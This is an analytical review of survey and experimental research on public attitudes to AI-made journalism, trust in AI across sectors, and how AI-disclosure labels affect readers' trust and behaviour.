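Comfort with these tasks hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The only rise of more than 2 points was for headlines, from 38% to 41%. Over the same period, people came to believe that journalists used AI more for every task that both surveys covered. For writing articles, that belief rose from 27% to 34%, while comfort rose from 31% to 33%.

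People's answers about specific tasks are hard to reconcile with their answers about news in general. In 2025, only 21% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with human oversight, yet 33% were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article under the same conditions. Using artificial presenters was the only task that fewer than 21% were comfortable with. In 2024, about 31% were comfortable with AI writing articles and about 32% were uncomfortable.

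One explanation is that people imagine AI doing every task when they read "mostly by AI". Someone who accepts machine translation but dislikes artificial presenters might reject news made mostly by AI because of the presenters. This would explain why general comfort is close to comfort with the least popular task. Another is that "AI" sounds worse as a general idea than as a way of doing a particular job.

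### Which subjects people accept

People's comfort also depends on the subject of the news. In 2024, Fletcher and Nielsen asked about ten subjects, again for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. The scores below are the percentage of people who were comfortable minus the percentage who were uncomfortable.

| Subject | All ages | Ages 18–24 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −33 | −20 | 13 points |
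| Crime | −25 | −16 | 9 points |
| International news | −21 | −8 | 13 points |
| Local news | −13 | −2 | 11 points |
| Business | −11 | +3 | 14 points |
| Celebrity and entertainment | −2 | +8 | 10 points |
| Science and technology | 0 | +5 | 5 points |
| Arts and culture | +2 | +8 | 6 points |
| Sports | +5 | +17 | 12 points |
| Fashion and beauty | +7 | +15 | 8 points |

People object most where a mistake could affect a vote or someone's reputation. A wrong football score is annoying, but readers can easily find the right one.

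The average score across the ten subjects is −9. For news in general, made in the same way, the score calculated from the shares above is between −25 and −33, about the same as for crime and politics. So when people think of "news" made by AI, they seem to picture serious news rather than match reports or fashion. Publishers that use AI for sports results may meet less resistance than the general figures suggest.

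Abu-Fadel reports that people were especially uncomfortable with commentary and opinion made by AI in 2026, and Aarli-Grøndalen reports the same for Norway. The 2024 list had no such category, so this discomfort may not be new. It is understandable, since a column is supposed to tell readers what a particular person thinks. Yet at large American newspapers, AI use is more common in opinion articles than in news articles, mainly because of guest writers.

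### Countries, age groups and knowledge of AI

The comfort gap appeared in all six countries in 2025. It was largest in the United Kingdom and Denmark, and smallest in Japan and Argentina. Abu-Fadel reports that people in all nine countries preferred human involvement in 2026.

Countries where more people use AI don't reliably have smaller comfort gaps. Argentina had the highest weekly AI use of the six countries in 2025 and Japan the lowest, yet both had small gaps. In Norway, 57% of people used AI weekly in 2026, more than in any other surveyed country except Argentina, but the comfort gap was 52 points, only slightly below the average of 55.

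Young people are more open to AI-made news, though most of them are not comfortable with it either. In 2024, 22% of those aged 18 to 24 were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 30% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight. 61% were comfortable with human-made news, a little higher than the average for all ages. The gap between their comfort with human-made news and with news made entirely by AI was 39 points, compared with 44 for the whole sample. Growing up with AI may explain some of the difference, but young people were also slightly more comfortable with every other way of making news.

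The Norwegian figures comparing people who know a lot about AI with those who know little may partly reflect age. Aarli-Grøndalen reports that the youngest adults in Norway use AI the most and score lowest on knowledge of it. If they are also more comfortable with AI-made news, as young people were in 2024, low scorers would appear more comfortable even if knowledge had no effect. People who know little about AI may also be more likely to choose "neither" or "don't know". Still, the figures don't support the idea that people dislike AI-made news because they don't understand the technology.

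### The case for a settled preference

Comfort with AI-made news has barely changed, while weekly AI use in the core countries has almost tripled. People may have a settled preference for human journalism that their own use of AI does not affect.

In 2024, Fletcher and Nielsen observed that people who used AI tools tended to rate them fairly well and trust them. They expected public opinion to change, most likely towards cautious optimism, if later users felt the same and AI became part of everyday life. AI has since become routine for many people, and Simon found that most of those who rely on it for information trust its answers. But comfort with AI-made news has not risen.

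A rough calculation shows how much it might have risen. Imagine that 25% of weekly AI users in 2024 were comfortable with fully AI-made news. They were 18% of the public, so about 11.6% of everyone else must have been comfortable to produce the average of 14%. If new users had come to think like the old ones, comfort in 2026 would have been

0.51 × 25% + 0.49 × 11.6% ≈ 18%.

Instead it was 12%. Either using AI does little to make people comfortable with AI-made news, or something else has reduced their comfort at the same time.

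Relying on AI is consistent with wanting humans to make the news. Someone can ask ChatGPT to explain how pensions work and still want the local paper to send a reporter to the council meeting. People using a chatbot decide what to ask and can ask again if the answer is poor, but they may want newspaper reporting to come from a person who was there and who will take responsibility for any mistakes.

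If this reading is right, comfort with fully AI-made news should stay low even after people get used to labels and AI features. People who have knowingly read AI-made articles should be about as uncomfortable as people who never have. Publishers should also be able to attract readers by advertising that humans made their news.

### The case for an untested opinion

The other possible explanation is that opinions have stayed the same because people still rarely knowingly encounter AI journalism. AI use has grown mostly through research, advice and factual questions, which don't show people what AI-written news is like. Few people get news from AI, and only about a quarter remember seeing an AI label in the past week.

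The answers about tasks and subjects fit this reading well. People with firm views about AI in journalism should give similar answers to similar questions, but comfort is 12 points higher when the question asks about "the text of an article" instead of "news". Many people also have no opinion. When asked about particular subjects in 2024, between a third and a half of respondents chose "neither" or "don't know", more than for news in general. Asking people to think about a concrete case seems to make them less sure.

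Differences between countries also offer some support for the idea that people become more comfortable with AI-made news once they have seen it and found it unremarkable. In 2025, seeing AI labels daily was most common in Japan and Argentina, which had the smallest comfort gaps, and least common in the United Kingdom and Denmark, which had the largest. But Japanese and Argentine respondents are more positive about AI on most of the survey's questions, and publishers may label AI more openly where readers don't mind it.

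Norway fits this reading less well. In 2026, according to Aarli-Grøndalen, 31% of Norwegians had seen an AI summary on a news site in the past week, the highest share of the nine countries and above the average of 20%. But Norwegians were only 2 points more comfortable than average with fully AI-made news. Seeing a few AI-written bullet points above a journalist's article may not help readers judge how they would feel if AI had written the whole article, though.

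If this reading is right, comfort will change once people knowingly encounter more AI-made news. Good experiences would raise it, and a run of invented quotations would lower it. The share of undecided people should shrink. Countries where publishers label a lot of AI-made news should also start to differ from countries where they don't.

A settled preference is the better explanation for people's discomfort with news made entirely by AI. More than half said they were uncomfortable with it in 2024, and comfort has not risen in either survey since. Opinion looks much less settled on news that humans and AI make together, because acceptance ranges from 19% to 55% depending on the task. The 12% figure is therefore a good reason for a newspaper to worry about replacing its reporters with AI, but not about using AI to check spelling.

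Researchers could help separate the two readings further by checking, within each country, whether people who remember seeing AI labels are more or less comfortable than people of the same age and with the same interest in news who don't. Only the second reading predicts a difference. But people who notice labels may be the ones who already care about AI, a problem that experiments avoid by randomly choosing who sees a label.

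## Why people expect AI to make news worse

Some of the discomfort with AI-made news seems to come from how people expect AI to affect it. Simon and colleagues asked people whether news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, was likely to have more or less of each of eleven qualities than news made entirely by a human journalist.

The researchers summarize the answers with a net score, which is the percentage of people who chose "much more" or "somewhat more" minus the percentage who chose "much less" or "somewhat less". If 21% expected AI to make news more trustworthy and 40% expected it to make news less trustworthy, the score would be −19. A score near zero can mean either that most people expect no change or that large, roughly equal shares expect opposite changes.

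| Expected effect of AI on news, 2025 | Net score |
|---|---|
| Cheaper to make | +39 |
| Up to date | +22 |
| Easier to understand | +12 |
| Informative | +8 |
| Entertaining | +2 |
| Unbiased | +1 |
| Accurate | −2 |
| Distinctive | −4 |
| Relevant | −5 |
| Transparent | −8 |
| Trustworthy | −19 |

Simon and colleagues conclude that, to some extent, people think AI will mainly benefit publishers. The top score fits that conclusion, but the next three scores are all for things readers would enjoy.

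Expecting more mistakes can't be the only reason people distrust AI-made news. If it were, the scores for accuracy and trustworthiness should be about the same, but they are 17 points apart. The share of people who expect AI to make news more accurate is within 2 points of the share who expect it to make news less accurate, a difference the researchers treat as meaningless.

Expectations differ widely between countries. In Japan and Argentina people expect AI to improve most of these qualities, while in the UK they expect it to make many of them worse. But the order of the qualities is similar everywhere. Opinions became slightly firmer between 2024 and 2025. In 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten, people still expected AI to make news cheaper but less transparent and less trustworthy.

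### Whether editors check AI's work

The question about qualities included the phrase "some human oversight", so people's answers depend on how much they believe that oversight happens. In 2025, 33% thought that human editors always or often check AI output before publishing it, 31% said "sometimes" and 17% didn't know. The share who said "always" or "often" was 44% in Argentina and 42% in Japan, but only 25% in the UK.

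Belief in checking rises steadily with trust in the news.

| Trust in the news in their country | Share of respondents | Think editors always or often check |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly trust | 8% | 57% |
| Somewhat trust | 39% | 40% |
| Neither | 26% | 27% |
| Somewhat distrust | 19% | 25% |
| Strongly distrust | 8% | 19% |

Distrust of AI-made news is partly distrust of news organisations. Few people have seen how a newsroom handles AI output, so most must be judging from their general opinion of the press. If two readers agree that AI makes a lot of mistakes, but one trusts her newspaper's editors to catch them and the other assumes that nobody checks, they will probably give different answers about AI-made news.

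The influence could also run the other way, with people losing trust in the news because they think editors publish AI output without reading it. But low trust in news is much older than generative AI. Nielsen describes a study of 115 countries in which he and Fletcher found that fewer than half of people trusted the news in the 1980s, and that average trust has declined since. It has kept falling since ChatGPT appeared. The Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report (2026) found trust at its lowest since the series began measuring it in 2015.

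Even among people who strongly trust the news, 43% did not say that editors regularly check AI output, so distrust of the press can't be the whole explanation. They may doubt that anyone has time to check everything AI produces.

In 2025, 43% of people expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets would use AI, and 28% expected small ones. Publishers may be able to change people's minds, as belief in regular checking rose by 6 points in Denmark in a year. Simon and colleagues suggest that Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI may have helped, but warn that transparency measures may not be enough on their own.

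### How news compares with other sectors

In 2025 the researchers also asked people whether they expected various organisations' use of AI to make their own experience of dealing with those organisations better or worse. The net scores are the share who expected it to be better minus the share who expected it to be worse.

| Sector, 2025 | Net score |
|---|---|
| Search engine companies | +26 |
| Scientists | +22 |
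| Healthcare professionals | +18 |
| Retailers | +15 |
| Social media companies | +9 |
| Ordinary people | +8 |
| Banks and other financial institutions | +6 |
| Military | +5 |
| Law enforcement | +3 |
| News media | −3 |
| National government | −6 |
| Politicians and political parties | −13 |

The news media are one of only three sectors with a negative score, but −3 is close to an even split. People don't seem to object to heavy use of AI in itself. Search engine companies have the highest score in the table, yet 67% of respondents thought they used AI always or often, compared with 51% for the news media. Simon and colleagues caution that most people know little about how these institutions use AI, and that their answers partly reflect how popular culture and the news portray it.

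The 2026 ranking is similar at the top and bottom. Nielsen reports that, across the nine countries, people who expected politicians' use of AI to make society worse outnumbered those who expected it to make society better by 25 percentage points. Pessimists also outnumbered optimists for social media companies, the government and the news media, but by much smaller margins. Optimists again far outnumbered pessimists for science and healthcare, and they also outnumbered them for AI companies and banks.

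The 2026 question was about society and the 2025 question was about people's own experience, so the drop from −13 to −25 for politicians doesn't necessarily mean that people have become gloomier. People tend to be more pessimistic about society than about their own lives. In 2025, 33% expected AI to make their own lives better and 19% worse, while for society they split almost evenly, at 32% and 33%. Someone may enjoy an AI-improved social media feed and still worry about what such feeds do to elections, which could be why the score for social media companies went from positive to negative.

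However, Nielsen adds that a 2026 question about people's personal lives gave very similar results for the sectors, so the switch to "society" may matter less than it seems. The new countries can't explain the change by themselves either. If the six core countries had stayed at −13, Australia, Finland and Norway would need to average

(9 × −25 − 6 × −13) / 3 = −49.

Some of the decline for politicians may therefore be real. In the US, at least, people have had many chances to notice AI in campaigns. Nielsen cites an estimate from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that campaigns had spent more than $137 million by mid-October airing midterm election ads with AI-generated content.

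### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The 2026 report uses a model of trust from management research to explain why people are hopeful about some sectors and not others. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed the model in 1995 to explain why people in organisations trust one another. They defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party without being able to monitor or control them. In their model, this willingness depends on three beliefs about the other party and on how trusting a person is in general.

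- **Ability** is the belief that the other party has the skills for the task.
- **Benevolence** is the belief that the other party wants to do good for the person who trusts them, beyond any profit to themselves.
- **Integrity** is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the person finds acceptable, which includes being honest.

Ability, benevolence and integrity don't always occur together. A skilled surgeon who recommends operations that patients don't need has ability but lacks benevolence. A newsroom shows ability if it uses AI without publishing errors, benevolence if it uses AI to serve readers and not only to save money, and integrity if it is honest about what AI wrote and does the checking it promises.

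According to fg-zettelkasten, the 2026 report finds that, across sectors, pessimism about a sector's use of AI is associated with a belief that the sector is dishonest. This "honesty problem" may help explain the 2025 scores for news. People were evenly split on accuracy, which is mostly a matter of ability, but the score for transparency, which is a matter of integrity, was clearly negative. The match is loose because the 2025 question was not designed to test the model and "trustworthy" could cover all three beliefs.

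If honesty is the main problem, better AI models will do little to solve it. A model that makes half as many mistakes makes a newspaper more capable, but it gives readers no new reason to believe that editors are open about using AI. Readers' doubts have some basis, at least in the United States, where Russell and colleagues found that only seven of 200 articles flagged as involving AI disclosed it.

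The entry also states that perceived dishonesty causes pessimism, but a single survey can't establish that. Many people thought politicians were dishonest long before AI. Someone who dislikes politicians may call them dishonest and expect bad results from their use of AI without one belief causing the other. If so, the question about AI might mostly measure a sector's existing reputation.

AI companies don't fit the honesty explanation well. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys in Europe and America have found widespread distrust of the technology executives who promote AI. Yet more people in the 2026 survey expected AI companies' use of AI to make society better than expected it to make society worse. Perhaps people believe these companies are competent enough to benefit society even if their executives can't be trusted, in which case ability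 can sometimes outweigh doubts about integrity.

People's trust in AI products also varies by owner. Nielsen reports that in 2025 more people trusted than distrusted ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but more people distrusted than trusted AI systems they saw as part of social media companies. These systems do much the same things, so the difference probably has a lot to do with their owners' reputations.

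### What the AI literacy test can show

Another possible explanation for pessimism is that people don't understand AI. The 2026 survey uses 52 true-or-false statements from SAIL4ALL, an AI literacy test that covers five areas of knowledge. To keep the survey short, each respondent sees only some of the statements, a method called matrix sampling.

Suppose that each person answered 13 statements chosen at random. With about 18,000 respondents, every statement would still get

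18,000 × 13 / 52 = 4,500

answers, or 500 per country. That is plenty for estimating what the public knows, but it makes each person's own score less reliable. Someone who guessed every answer would get half right on average, and luck would typically move the result by about 14 percentage points on 13 statements, compared with 7 on all 52. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the link between literacy and attitudes may be somewhat stronger than the small differences in the survey suggest.

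Among people who have heard of a similar number of AI systems, high scorers use and trust AI slightly less. The following invented example shows why accounting for awareness can matter.

| Share who use AI | Low literacy scores | High literacy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of few AI systems | 24 of 80 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Have heard of many AI systems | 14 of 20 (70%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
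| Everyone | 38 of 100 (38%) | 57 of 100 (57%) |

In the bottom row, high scorers use AI much more. But most of them have heard of many systems, and people who have heard of many systems use AI more regardless of their score. Within each of the first two rows, high scorers use AI 5 points less. Researchers usually make this kind of comparison with a statistical model, which can handle many levels of awareness at once.

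Even this comparison doesn't show that knowing more about AI changes people's attitudes, because high and low scorers may also differ in age, occupation or other ways that could affect those attitudes. Distrust of AI could also lead to higher scores. High scorers mainly know more about AI's limitations, and people who already distrust AI have more reason to read about its failures. Distrustful people may even score well without knowing much, if they answer "true" whenever a statement describes something AI does badly.

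Holding awareness constant also leaves out one way that AI literacy could increase use. People who learn about AI probably hear of more systems, and some of them will then try one. Teaching people about AI could therefore increase use overall, even if the adjusted difference is negative.

People's trust in a newspaper that explains AI may also change differently from their trust in AI. Trusting News's *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* reports that people with low trust in news trusted a news organisation more after seeing one piece of its AI literacy content. Trusting News's purpose is to help newsrooms earn trust, and one good impression may not last, but the finding fits the idea that honesty matters more to readers than the technology.

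### Why AI users are more optimistic

The 2026 survey found that people who use AI intensively are much more optimistic than people who never use it. Using AI may make people more optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to start using it.

If use makes people optimistic, optimism should spread as use does. Suppose that weekly users are 40 points more likely than other people to expect AI to improve their lives, and that using AI causes the whole difference. Between 2024 and 2025, weekly use rose by 16 points in the six core countries, so the share of optimists should have risen by

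0.16 × 40 ≈ 6 points.

But Simon and colleagues found that people's expectations for their own lives and for society had changed little since the year before. In the United States, the share of people who expected AI to make society better fell by 6 points, even though AI use grew there too. Bad news about AI could have lowered everyone's optimism and hidden any increase that came from using it, but there is no sign that optimism grew as use did.

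Even Generation Z Americans who use AI daily did not become more positive about it over the past year, according to Live in the Future, a website that cites data from the polling company Gallup. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reports that anger about AI is rising fast in that generation, which uses AI more than any other.

There is also direct evidence that pessimists avoid AI. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, based on an American survey, 37% of non-users said they avoided AI because they distrusted it, and 29% were worried about its wider effects on society. According to iMEdD Lab, a journalism site, the Digital News Report also suggests that doubts about trustworthiness are probably slowing the adoption of chatbots for news. People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, and some may never have tried AI because they saw no need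 for it.

People who have never used AI are increasingly likely to have heard of it. In 2024, 60% of respondents had never used a standalone system, and 22% had not heard of any on the researchers' list. A year later the figures were 39% and 10%. The share of never-users who had heard of at least one system therefore rose from about 63% to 74%. As awareness of AI spreads, those who still don't use it are more likely to have decided against it.

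This sorting can lower the share of optimists among both users and non-users without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 33 of 100 people are optimistic about AI and 18 people use it, including 15 of the optimists, then 83% of users and 22% of non-users are optimistic. If use later grows to 51 people, including 28 of the optimists, those shares fall to 55% and 10%. The institute could look for this pattern in its three years of data. If using AI made people optimistic, the share of optimists among users should fall much less as new people join.

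Other differences between the groups probably contribute. Young people and people in more skilled jobs use AI more. People under 35 were also more optimistic about AI than older people in 2025, and people in more skilled jobs may have more to gain from it at work.

On this evidence, the divide has more to do with who starts using AI than with how using it changes people's views. Good experiences with AI may still explain part of the divide, since most people who rely on it for information trust its answers. Measuring how much they explain would require a study that followed the same people from before they started using AI.

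According to Abu-Fadel, Simon argues that the divide matters because public institutions increasingly make decisions about AI that affect everyone, including people who never use it. Newspapers that adopt AI face a similar problem, because their most loyal readers may be among the hardest to convince. Older people are the most likely to turn first to a preferred news organisation and the least likely to use AI.

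## What happens when readers are told AI was used

People may not react to AI-made news the way they tell a survey they would. To test this, researchers randomly split people into groups, give them all the same article, tell only some groups that AI was involved, and compare the reactions. The random split should make the groups similar in age, politics and interest in news, so a difference too large to be chance must come from being told about the AI.

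These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether readers think an article is accurate, whether they trust the outlet, whether they are willing to read on or share the article, and whether they actually read or subscribe. One can change without the others. Someone can believe an AI-written match report is accurate, trust the newspaper less for publishing it, and still finish it because nobody else covered the match.

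### One experiment from start to finish

*Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on AI labels in news. Simon later joined the Reuters Institute's survey.

The researchers recruited 1,483 American adults through Prolific and had each of them read one of three articles, about the film Barbie, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. A start-up's AI system had written all three, and the byline named an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Only some participants, chosen at random, saw a notice above the article saying that AI had written it.

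Participants then rated how trustworthy the outlet was, from 0 to 10. The average was 5.9 without the notice and 5.5 with it. Individual ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2.35 points, so two groups could differ a little by luck. If about 740 people were in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(2.3² / 740 + 2.4² / 740) ≈ 0.12.

The gap of 0.4 points is more than three times that, and chance alone would very rarely produce it.

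The effect is still small, at about 0.17 standard deviations (0.4 divided by 2.35). If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had seen the notice would give the lower rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the notice had no effect.

Readers thought less of the outlet when they saw a notice that AI was used, but they didn't think its article was any worse. On a four-point scale, they rated the article's accuracy 2.06 on average without the notice and 2.03 with it, and their ratings of its fairness were also about the same.

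Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news most and those who knew most about how journalists work. People who didn't trust the news at all gave similar ratings with or without the notice. The experiment gives no sign that readers who suspect journalists of bias would prefer a machine, as some in the industry had hoped.

Toff and Simon also gave some participants a list, at the end of the article, of the news reports that the AI system had drawn on. For these participants, the notice made little difference to trust. Adding such a list is an easy remedy if it works for real newspapers, but the result may not carry over because readers had no existing opinions about Intelligent Press.

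### Why a label makes headlines less believable

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) did find that the label affected how accurate people judged headlines to be. In the first of its two experiments, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how likely they would be to share them.

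An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.7 percentage points on average, while a label reading "false" lowered them by 9.3. People therefore don't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". The AI label reduced belief in true headlines about as much as in false ones, so it didn't help people tell them apart. It also reduced belief in human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

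Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals on a six-point scale. Labelling the ChatGPT headlines lowered their accuracy rating by 0.21 points, which removed almost all of that advantage.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and the UK, tested what readers think the label means. Some groups received a definition before they saw any headlines. When the label was defined to mean that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, it had no measurable effect. The same was true when it meant that a journalist had chosen the topic and sources and AI had written a first draft. When it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, ratings fell by 0.08 points. They fell by a similar amount, 0.10 points, when readers received no definition, which suggests that readers who get no explanation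 assume AI did all the work.

Altay and Gilardi point out that the notice in Toff and Simon's trust experiment described the AI as fully autonomous. Trust in a newspaper whose editors rework an AI draft might therefore fall by less than the 0.4 points found in that experiment.

A single word in a label can matter too. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider tested three labels on 415 people. Readers found news most credible when it was labeled AI-influenced and least credible when it was labeled AI-generated. That gives publishers a reason to choose the vaguest word, which would defeat the purpose of a label.

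Lower accuracy ratings don't necessarily make a text less persuasive. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average with or without an AI label, even though most participants believed the labels. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes labels will protect voters from AI-written propaganda.

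### Willingness to read on

In an earlier Swiss survey, 29% of people said they would read news made entirely by AI, compared with 84% for news made without it. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to actual articles.

In a study in German-speaking Switzerland, 599 adults each read two excerpts about Swiss politics, cut off at 150 words. One group read excerpts by journalists at the public broadcaster SRF. Another read ChatGPT's rewrites of SRF articles, and a third read articles that ChatGPT had written from only SRF's headline and opening summary. Participants rated the excerpts before they learned who or what had written them.

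The ratings for credibility, readability and expertise were practically the same in all three groups, and the researchers ran a test that ruled out any gap larger than 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The dislike of AI news that people express in surveys therefore can't come only from noticing that it is badly written, at least for short excerpts. The ratings don't show that the AI versions were correct, because readers can't easily spot an invented fact in fluent prose.

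After learning how their articles were produced, people in the two AI groups were *more* willing to continue reading than those in the human group, by 0.57 points for the rewrites and 0.70 for the fully AI-generated articles. That is more than half a standard deviation, about three times the size of the effect on trust in Toff and Simon's experiment. But all three groups were about equally willing to read AI-generated news in future.

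Gilardi and colleagues suspect that the cause is curiosity. Someone who rates an article highly and then learns that ChatGPT wrote it may want to look again for signs they missed. That interest would probably fade after many labelled articles. A newspaper would also normally show the label before or while people read, which the experiment didn't test.

### What readers do

All the results so far are ratings or intentions. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers showed 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, from the website The Conversation. They randomly varied whether the article came with a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, and whether a line under the picture gave its source. Participants decided whether to sign up for the site's weekly newsletter, then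 said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

| Picture shown | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor its label measurably changed sign-ups. But the label raised the share of people who thought the AI image was AI-generated by only about 6 percentage points, and almost half of those who saw the labelled version still thought it was a photograph.

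People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, whichever picture they had seen. If the belief caused that whole gap, the label would have reduced sign-ups by only

0.058 × 10 ≈ 0.6 points,

far too little for this experiment to detect. The result therefore shows that a label few people take in costs an outlet little. Readers may still mind AI images when they notice them.

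Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but their evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings. The experiment randomised which picture people saw, but not what they believed about it. Since 47% mistook an uncredited photograph for AI, many were evidently guessing, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to guess AI. The researchers also made a stricter estimate, using only the change in belief that the random labels produced. It suggests that thinking an image is AI-generated lowers people's opinion of the outlet, but it is too imprecise to establish the effect on sign-ups.

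They also report that AI images raised sign-ups by about 10 points among people who misjudged the picture's origin. This compares people who took an AI image for a photograph with people who took a photograph for an AI image, so it is the same gap between those who didn't suspect AI and those who did. It doesn't show that AI images attract readers, and so isn't a reason to use them without disclosure.

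The best evidence on actual reading and subscribing comes from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz in February and March 2025. Half had to work out which pictures AI had generated, and the other half had to name the countries where photographs were taken. The AI quiz was meant to show people how hard it is to recognise a fake. People who took it got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the other quiz.

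People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, and their trust in news outlets, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, fell slightly. Yet among the roughly 6,000 participants whose activity the researchers could follow, the AI group made about 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper over the next three days than the other group. Five months later, the share who were still subscribers was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group. With about 3,100 people in each group, that works out at roughly 90 cancellations instead of 126.

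Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Fakes make every source less reliable, but they affect a newspaper that checks its pictures less than they affect social media. The newspaper's advantage grows, so people may use it more even while trusting it a little less.

The experiment was about AI fakes in general, not the newspaper's own use of AI. A label on one of its own articles could have the opposite effect if subscribers are paying for human checking. The result does show that a fall in measured trust need not mean fewer readers, but it is a limited guide to other papers because the participants were loyal subscribers to a respected one. The researchers have registered a follow-up with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, some of whom get an article on spotting deepfake videos (Campante et al. (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact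 on News Consumption*).

### Notices that say what AI did and who checked it

If readers assume the worst when a label is vague, a more detailed notice should help. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a test of this idea, which the organisation ran with Toff. Some participants saw a notice that only disclosed the use of AI. Others saw versions that added, step by step, how journalists had used AI, that a person had reviewed the result, and why the journalists had used it. People had more confidence in the news organisation when the notice explained more. But confidence was highest when there was no notice or when the notice said no AI was used, so explanation seems to restore only some of the trust lost through disclosure.

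*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a laboratory study. Participants first read articles with no notice, then articles with either a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice listed what AI had done, mentioned that human editors had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors.

| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
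|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The large fall in subscriptions comes from an analysis of only 34 people. The 28% is 10 of 36 decisions, and six more subscriptions would have matched the rate for the one-line notice. Everyone also read the articles without a notice first, so boredom could explain part of the drop from 50%. On the trust questionnaire, detailed notices did clearly worse only for lifestyle articles.

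The two studies may disagree because their notices described different uses of AI. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one listed work on structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may therefore have reacted to learning that AI had done more, rather than to the length of the notice. Trusting News used a broader sample of Americans and added its explanations one at a time, so its test is better evidence of whether explaining AI use helps.

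The extra source checks are not necessarily bad for publishers. Participants had to spend a token to see an article's source, and in interviews more of them said they did this out of interest in the topic than out of concern about trust. A notice that leads readers to check where a story came from is arguably working as intended.

About two thirds of the participants preferred the detailed notice, even though it did worse. Most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to click for more. However, Trusting News found that only 44% of people noticed labels that appeared when they hovered the cursor over them, compared with more than 80% for labels in a sidebar or at the bottom of the article. Readers therefore have to be able to see that AI was used without clicking, and only the details can be left behind a click.

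In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod (2026) lists other ideas from readers, such as a graphic showing AI's share of the work. It isn't clear how a newsroom would measure that share when a reporter researched the article, AI drafted it and an editor rewrote it, so the graphic could look more precise than it is. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) found that text was the least effective way to show how people and AI had worked together, but that some graphics misled readers. One kind of timeline made AI's part seem larger in articles written mainly by people, and another made articles written mainly by AI seem more human.

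### When publishers should label

More than 80% of the participants in Toff and Simon's experiment wanted news organisations to tell them when they use AI, including participants in the group that trusted the outlet less after being told. Trusting News reported the same reaction outside the laboratory. When ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added AI notices to real stories, 42% of the readers who answered a survey said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said more likely. These readers had chosen to respond and most had a university degree, so they don't represent the public, but they are the kind of committed readers that newspapers most need to keep.

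A publisher that discloses its use of AI can therefore be trusted less than one that uses AI without saying so. Lynn Walsh of Trusting News argues in WYSU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) that journalists should always disclose AI use, even if trust falls. She recommends explaining how using AI benefited the community and linking to the newsroom's AI policy.

The strongest reason to label AI use is honesty. If trust falls when readers learn how an article was made, their higher trust beforehand depended on not knowing. In the survey of the ten newsrooms' readers, 30% thought news organisations should never use AI. Those readers may be unreasonable, but without labels they can't choose to read something else.

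A more practical reason to label AI articles is the trust a newspaper could lose if it is found out. Suppose it publishes 100 unlabelled AI articles, each with a 1% chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one is exposed is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If labelling lowers trust by 0.4 points, as in Toff and Simon's experiment, not labelling has the larger expected loss when exposure would lower trust by more than about 0.6 points (0.4 ÷ 0.63). None of these experiments measured the effect of exposure, but a reader who feels deceived will probably react more strongly than one who reads a notice. The risk of exposure is also growing because AI detectors let outsiders check thousands of articles at once.

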